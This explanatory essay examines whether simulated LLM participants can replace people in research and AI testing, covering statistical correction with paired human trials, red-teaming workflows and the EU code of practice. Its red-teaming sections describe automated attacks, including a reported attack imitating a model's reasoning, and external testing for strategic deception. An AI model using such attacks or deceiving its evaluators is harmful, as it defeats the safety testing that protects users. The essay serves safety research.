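The objection that simulations misrepresent people is mainly about evidence, because a more accurate model would fix the problem. Misrepresentation matters especially for groups that others have long spoken for. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson give the example of autistic people, many of whom wanted accommodations and less stigma while relatives and carers argued for medical treatment. Some researchers have also studied blindness by blindfolding sighted people, who don't navigate the world as blind people do. A perfect simulation would avoid such mistakes, but blind people would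 still not have taken part in the research.

### What a surprising answer is worth

Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's judgments of 464 moral scenarios correlated with people's at 0.95, but there were still some clear disagreements. People condemned coaches who cheered for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not, and GPT-3.5 judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

*AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2023) replies that none of the uses Dillion and colleagues propose would replace participants. Generating hypotheses never required participants. Using a model to check human results afterwards assumes that the human results are the main evidence. Testing survey questions on a model may miss the confusing sentences a trial is meant to catch, because a model that reads very well won't stumble over them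 as people do.

Their most important point concerns surprising results. If a model's judgment of a new scenario is unexpected, researchers can't tell whether they have learned something about people or found a fault in the model, so they have to ask people anyway. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that most people would approve of some unusual act. A simulation that is right 80% of the time, whatever the truth, predicts that they would. The chance that it is correct is

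(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

The surprising prediction is still more likely to be wrong than right. If the simulation were right 95% of the time, the prediction's chance of being right would rise to about 68%, so this objection weakens as simulations improve.

Harding and colleagues add that a model's accuracy doesn't last. Moral opinions can change quickly, as Americans' attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s, and a model trained earlier would miss the change. Retraining can help only after people have expressed their new views somewhere. But the two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Dillion and colleagues also wrote that models would probably never fully replace human participants.

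*Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (Lin, 2024), an earlier version of *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, groups such objections under six mistakes. The last column of the table gives an assessment of whether accurate predictions would remove each mistake.

| Mistake | Lin's objection | Would accuracy remove it? |
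|---|---|---|
| Equating text prediction with human intelligence | Models learn from text, without a body or a life | Yes, if researchers need only predictions |
| Treating a model as the average person | Developers build models to outperform people, and their training text favours some groups | Yes |
| Treating agreement as explanation | Different processes can produce the same answer | No |
| Treating a model as a person | Fluent text tempts readers to see beliefs and feelings in it | No, and it could make the temptation stronger |
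| Treating identity as a fixed essence | A prompt such as "Black woman" implies a single outlook | Partly |
| Using model data as human evidence | Only human data can show whether the model is right | Only until people or conditions change |

Most of these mistakes concern evidence, and how serious they are depends on what the researcher wants to know. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, traces much of the dispute to a disagreement about whether accurate results are enough to justify a model whose workings nobody understands. They may be enough for a developer who wants to know how many customers will abandon a booking, but they aren't enough for a psychologist who wants to know how people reach a moral judgment. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), for example, the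 models matched people's judgments but attributed different motives to the person being judged.

Lin also disagrees with Dillion and colleagues' claim that one model can stand for only one participant, arguing that a model has no single point of view and can play many people. Lin is right that a model isn't limited to one opinion, but a thousand answers from one model aren't equivalent to a thousand independent respondents.

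### Replies from the other side

Comparing simulations with an ideal human study is unfair, because real studies often fall well short of it. Anthis and colleagues point out that representative samples are hard to recruit, that many researchers can't afford them, and that people who decline to take part may differ from those who agree. One participant in Kapania and colleagues' study, herself a researcher, realised that she had recruited mainly through social media and so had missed people who are rarely online, much as a model trained on the internet does. The study's own participants all lived in the United States, and 16 of the 19 worked in universities. If a simulation predicted the whole population better than a narrow sample did, using the sample instead would give no more of a voice to the people it left out.

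Participation can also be token. Agnew and colleagues acknowledge that organisations often invite people to take part without letting them change anything. The people paid to play customers in the τ-bench experiments carried out an errand the researchers had set and had no say in what the agent should do. Replacing them with a model takes away some paid work and the right to complain, but very little influence. The argument from inclusion is therefore much weaker for such tests than for a project in which patients help decide what a medical chatbot is for. Critics can reply that token participation is a reason to give people more influence, but companies would then have to change how they run human studies as well as keep running them.

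Simulation may also make it possible to ask questions that nobody could afford to ask real people. Anthis and colleagues suggest using it to explore large policy changes before anyone tries them. If a small charity has 40 versions of a leaflet and no research budget, simulated readers might point out a confusing paragraph, and nobody is excluded, because the charity would not have asked anyone. This argument is strong when it is true, but *Cognitive Digital Twins* warns that institutions may prefer simulations because real people are slower, more expensive or more likely to resist. An employer who simulates workers' reactions to a pay cut could probably afford to ask them but may not want to hear their answer.

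The most widely accepted use is to simulate participants *before* a human study. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson consider this easier to justify than replacement, and Anthis and colleagues think simulations are already good enough for pilot studies. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes having simulated people from different groups answer a draft questionnaire and reading the models' reasoning to check whether they all understood the questions as intended. This partly answers Harding and colleagues' doubt about using models to test questions, since a model's reasoning may reveal an ambiguity even if the model has no trouble reading the question.

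When researchers pilot a study on simulated people, real participants may still answer the final questionnaire, but the simulation may influence what it asks. One researcher interviewed by Kapania and colleagues worried that simulated pilots would steer a project toward subjects that real participants would not have raised. Agnew and colleagues want people involved from when researchers decide what to study. Participants lose little if researchers use a simulated pilot only to improve the wording of a question, but they lose much more if researchers use it to choose which problems to ask about.

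### Red-teamers as searchers and as members of a group

Most objections about evidence don't apply to an automated red-teamer, since the failures it finds are real whether or not it resembles a person. It also doesn't need to portray an identity group fairly to find useful attacks. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's results suggest that developers who want a wider variety of attacks could use personas without demographics and avoid some stereotypes.

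The objections apply again when a tester's experience helps decide what counts as a failure. For example, a blind woman testing an app that describes photographs would look for pictures it describes wrongly, and a program could check many more than she could. But she would also rely on the app, and she might say that a wrong description of a dress is a nuisance, while a confident misreading of a medicine label should stop the release. A program could produce a similar ranking of harms, but the developers would need blind people to check it.

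Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson make a related exception to their advice on personas. In one test, they asked models what harms might come from an imaginary app for renting other people's personalities. Personas without demographics produced at least as many different ideas as personas with them, but the researchers did not compare these with people's ideas. They note that people in different social positions may anticipate different harms, and say that a developer who simulates people to get those insights runs the same risk of misrepresentation as someone simulating a political survey.

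People also have a stronger claim to be asked about some failures than about others. Almost any user could lose money to a prompt injection, and users probably care more that someone finds the weakness than who finds it. A chatbot that repeats slurs or gives worse advice in a particular dialect harms an identifiable group, whose members have a stronger claim to help decide which answers are unacceptable. A company could let them help decide without asking them to write attacks.

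Some members of an affected group would gladly leave the searching to a program because reading abuse can be distressing. Agnew and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who, in 2022, saw an advantage in using models because fewer people would have to do this "rather unsavory work". But a red-teamer who is tired of reading slurs has not necessarily agreed to give up a say in whether the chatbot is ready for release.

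## How can simulated and human testing be combined?

In a mixed design, researchers run many simulated trials, say 2,000, and correct the result with a smaller number of human ones, say 200. The correction works for averages, such as an agent's success rate, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of human participants needed. Red teams have to combine people and programs differently, because they are looking for failures that nobody has identified yet.

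### Two ways to justify a simulated result

Hullman and colleagues contrast two strategies. In heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers agree in some studies, then treat them as interchangeable in a related study that has no human data. In statistical calibration, they collect some human data in the new study and use it to correct the simulated results.

Heuristic validation does not guarantee accurate results for a new question. The model may have memorised the earlier studies, and even small errors can ruin a comparison between groups if the errors differ between them.

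Suppose supporters of two political parties each give an average of $50 to a charity. A simulation predicts $52 for one party and $48 for the other. If the parties are the same size, its overall average is exactly right, and each party's prediction is off by only 4%. But a researcher comparing the parties would find a $4 difference that doesn't exist, and with enough simulated donors it would be statistically significant.

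Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. When researchers used them in place of human labels in a statistical analysis, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Researchers could rule out such errors in a new study only by collecting human answers to the new question, which is what they hoped to avoid. If they can list every scenario of interest, such as all the versions of a game with different budgets and numbers of players, they can instead test a random sample of the list with people. The simulation's accuracy on the sample is then a fair estimate of its accuracy on the whole list, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. The estimate doesn't apply to scenarios that aren't on the list.

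### The corrected estimate

Suppose a company has a large pool of customer-service tasks and wants to know how often its agent would succeed with people.

1. It runs the agent with simulated customers on 2,000 tasks, and the agent succeeds in 75%.
2. It draws another 200 tasks at random from the same pool and gives each one to both a person and a simulated customer. The agent succeeds in 60% of these tasks with people and 74% with simulated customers.
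3. It subtracts the simulated result from the human one on the 200 paired tasks, which gives 60 − 74 = −14 points.
4. It adds this difference to the result of the large simulation, which gives 75 − 14 = 61%.

In general, if s is a simulated result, h is a human one, N is the number of simulated trials and n is the number of paired tasks,

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ s_j + (1/n) Σ (h_i − s_i)

where the first sum covers the large simulation and the second covers the pairs.

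The human trials alone gave 60%. Simulated customers did slightly worse on the 200 paired tasks than on the other 2,000, so the paired tasks were probably a little harder than average. The correction adds one percentage point to the human figure to allow for this.

The formula has no systematic bias, however inaccurate the simulator is. If the agent succeeded every time with simulated customers, the estimate would be 100 + (60 − 100) = 60%, which is the human result. Any single estimate can still be wrong by chance, because the 200 people may not be representative.

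Machine-learning researchers call this method prediction-powered inference. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that, for an average, it is the same as a formula that survey statisticians published in 1976. Mozer suggests that the method's new users could learn from survey statistics, for instance about how best to divide a limited sample.

### How many people the correction saves

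A correction is worth the trouble only if it makes the estimate more precise than the human trials would be on their own. Let σ² be the variance of both the human and the simulated results, and let ρ be the correlation between them across the paired tasks. With human trials alone, the variance of the estimate is σ²/n. With the correction, and with so many simulated trials that their average is almost exact, it is

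2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

which is smaller than σ²/n only if ρ is above 0.5. Below that, subtracting the simulated results adds more noise than it removes.

Simulated trials may not make the estimate more precise, even if their outcomes match the human ones on most tasks. Suppose the outcomes in the example matched on 152 of the 200 paired tasks. Of the other 48, the agent succeeded only with the simulated customer on 38 and only with the person on 10. The correlation would be about 0.49. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, would be about 3.5 points with or without the 2,000 simulated trials.

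Researchers can avoid this loss by giving the simulation less weight. The example can be rewritten as

60 + λ × (75 − 74)

where λ = 1 gives the plain correction and λ = 0 ignores the simulation. With equal variances and many simulated trials, the best weight is λ = ρ, and the variance becomes σ²(1 − ρ²)/n, which is never larger than with human trials alone. The table shows how many people a purely human study would need to match the precision of 200 paired trials.

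| Correlation between human and simulated results | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 125 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 154 | 228 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 267 |
| 0.7 | 333 | 392 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,053 |

In practice, researchers don't know the best weight and have to estimate it from the same small human sample. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for normally distributed data, the weighted correction improves on human trials alone only if the correlation is above 1/√(n − 2). That threshold is about 0.07 with 200 people but 0.24 with 20, so the method is least dependable when the human sample is small. Using the same people to choose the weight and estimate the average can also make the reported margin of error too small. Splitting the sample in two fixes that, but raises the required correlation to about 0.35 with 20 people.

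Combining simulated and human responses has improved precision only modestly so far. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone, a gain of about 13%. For a simple average, this gain implies a correlation of about 0.35 between the human and simulated decisions. In another project that used 100 human responses from large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

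Other studies suggest similar gains. When Dou and colleagues compared nine assistants, simulated and human ratings of single conversations had rank correlations of 0.36 and 0.33. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they copied, which would help about as much as adding 4% more participants.

A 13% gain on 200 people is equivalent to testing 26 more people. If a human trial cost $5, the 2,200 simulated trials would save $130 in human testing. At 23 cents each, the 2024 price of τ-bench's simulated customer, the simulated trials would cost $506. They would save money overall only if they cost less than about 6 cents each.

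A better simulator would help only if it better predicted which tasks go wrong with people. People often answer the same question differently on different days, which also limits how much a better simulator could help. Hullman and colleagues add that researchers who have recruited enough people to measure the simulator's bias well may no longer need the simulation. They think the method suits studies where precision matters a great deal and money is short, such as trials of health interventions.

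With savings this small, simulation may be more useful before a human study than during it. Jessica Hullman and colleagues cite a project that used simulated experiments to predict whether effects on people would be positive or negative, and got 10 of 12 right. Both mistakes concerned smaller effects. Hullman also suggests having a language model invent plausible but unexpected data, so that researchers can check whether their planned analysis would handle it.

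### Choosing the paired trials

The correction assumes that the paired trials and the large simulation come from the same population of tasks and users. The simplest way to ensure this is to pick the paired tasks at random. If the company gave people the 200 shortest tasks to save money, the 14-point difference would apply only to short tasks. Researchers can test some kinds of task more than others, as long as they know each task's chance of selection and weight the results to correct for it.

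The same applies to people. Seshadri and colleagues warned that a simulator may approximate some populations better than others. Their simulated success rate was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 percentage points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company that recruited only speakers of Standard American English for its human tests would make almost no correction to the simulated rate, and would still overestimate the agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by about 11 points.

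A single correction also fixes only the overall average, so it can leave the estimate too high for easy tasks and too low for hard ones. Calibration error measures this kind of error. With enough pairs, researchers can model how the simulator's error varies by task type and correct each type separately.

A company comparing two agents needs human trials with both, because simulated customers may overstate one agent's performance more than the other's. It also needs new human trials after a large change to an agent, since the old difference between simulated and human results may no longer apply. If it adjusts its persona prompt until the simulated results match those of the 200 people, it needs different people for the correction.

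The τ-bench experiment by Zhou and colleagues produced paired results for 165 errands, but those results could help correct a simulation only for similar errands, agents and customers. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised language models, instead paired each simulated user with one participant and gave it that person's profile, including their demographics and their own description of their values. In one version, the simulated user ranked four conversations the person had already had with different models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the four models and ranked them. If the simulated rankings match people's in the first version but not in the second, the fault probably lies in how the simulated users converse, not in how they judge.

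### Failures that don't appear in the average

Suppose an agent makes a dangerous mistake with one human customer in 1,000 and never with simulated ones. The chance that the mistake doesn't occur in 200 human trials is 0.999^200, or about 82%. In that case, the observed human and simulated rates are both zero, so the correction and the corrected estimate are zero too. The 2,000 simulated trials don't help, because simulated customers never cause the mistake. The human trials show only that the true rate is probably below about 1.5%, the usual upper limit when an event has not occurred in 200 trials.

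The correction compares only outcomes that researchers chose to record, so even a much larger human sample wouldn't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to look for. To find such failures, somebody has to explore the system without a fixed list of outcomes.

### Dividing the work of red-teaming

One sensible approach is for people to first explore a system freely and describe any new kind of failure they find. An automated red-teamer then tries to reproduce each failure with thousands of variations in wording, language and setting, to find out how widespread it is. A judging model sorts the results, and people check a sample of its decisions.

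People need to check a sample of the replies that the judge didn't flag, as well as a sample of those it did. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 replies as harmful. People read 100 of these, chosen at random, and agree that 80 are harmful, so about 400 of the flagged replies probably are. They also read 500 of the other 9,500 replies and find five harmful ones, which suggests about 95 among all the unflagged replies. The estimated total is 495 harmful replies, compared with 400 if people had checked only the flagged ones. The figure of 95 is rough, since finding five in 500 is consistent with anything from about 30 to 220 harmful replies among the 9,500. But people have read only 600 replies instead of 10,000, and only 85 of those were harmful.

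There is less evidence that people and programs working together find more than either alone. In the small persona study by Deng and colleagues, practitioners who did more editing of a program's suggested attacks had more successes. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people use their creativity to plan attacks and programs carry them out. But on their public hacking site, users who combined scripts with manual work solved 63.1% of their challenges, while those who used scripts alone solved 76.9%.

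That comparison can't settle the question, because users often chose their method after seeing how the challenge was going. Suppose 100 people attack a challenge with a script, and 70 succeed and stop. Of the other 30, 10 give up and 20 continue by hand, and 8 of those 20 succeed. The recorded success rate would be 70 out of 80 (87.5%) for scripts alone and 8 out of 20 (40%) for the combination, even though manual work raised the number of people who succeeded from 70 to 78.

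The labels add to the problem because a user counted as hybrid after at least one session of each kind on the same challenge, in any order. The group therefore includes people who gave up on one method before trying the other. Mulla and colleagues also think they mislabelled some manual sessions as automated. Someone who spent many sessions working by hand on a hard challenge was more likely to have one mislabelled and so be counted as a hybrid user. A fair test would randomly assign red-teamers of similar skill to work by hand, with a program or with both, and count the distinct failures each group found.

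Programs can now discover new kinds of attack as well as vary human ideas. OpenAI reports that an early version of GPT-Red discovered an attack that imitates a model's own reasoning, and that this attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. After the company used automated attacks in training, the rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A red team that relied on people for all new ideas would have missed this serious weakness, at least for a while. The case for giving people the open-ended work is strongest where someone has to recognise an unfamiliar harm.

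### What developers do

OpenAI has invested heavily in automation and still uses human red-teamers. In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, it called human red-teaming "a critical part of our safety work" and said it would expand GPT-Red alongside human and outside red-teaming, other safeguards and monitoring. It said it automated red-teaming because human exercises take a long time to design and run, and can't produce enough varied attacks to train a model to resist them.

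Developers have also given outside organisations access to models before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a campaign group's ratings of AI companies, reports that the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research tested for risks such as strategic deception, and that SecureBio combined automated evaluations of biological risk with manual red-teaming. However, one company limited evaluators' independence by letting them publish their results only after it had reviewed them and possibly removed some material.

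### What the European code says

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. The rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them dates from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers who follow the code are presumed to comply with the law.

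The code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires developers who sign the code to test for four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The test methods must suit the model and the risk. The code lists red-teaming, human uplift studies and simulations as examples, alongside benchmarks and other tests, so none of the three is compulsory in every case.

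A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. Researchers typically give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, such as a search engine, and compare how well they do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies should be a core measure of AI safety, because benchmarks and red-teaming don't show how much more harm a user could cause with the model than without it. Simulated participants are a poor substitute for human ones in these studies, because they may already have the knowledge a novice would have to get from the model.

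As well as measuring known risks, signatories must do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, although the code doesn't require people to do this testing. It also suggests surveys, interviews with ordinary people and community consultations to investigate how models affect people, including vulnerable groups, but again only as examples.

During development, signatories may use lighter automated evaluations that don't have to meet the code's full standards. Before release, their evaluations must have what the code calls external validity, meaning the results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A developer can show this by documenting how the test differs from real use. For a test with simulated users, that would include how they differ from real people. Paired human trials would measure these differences directly, though the code doesn't prescribe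 that method.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is no riskier than one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code suggests a public call lasting 20 business days as one way to search, and says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The qualifications it mentions, a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, clearly imply that people will be in charge of the testing, but the code doesn't specify how much of it they must do by hand.
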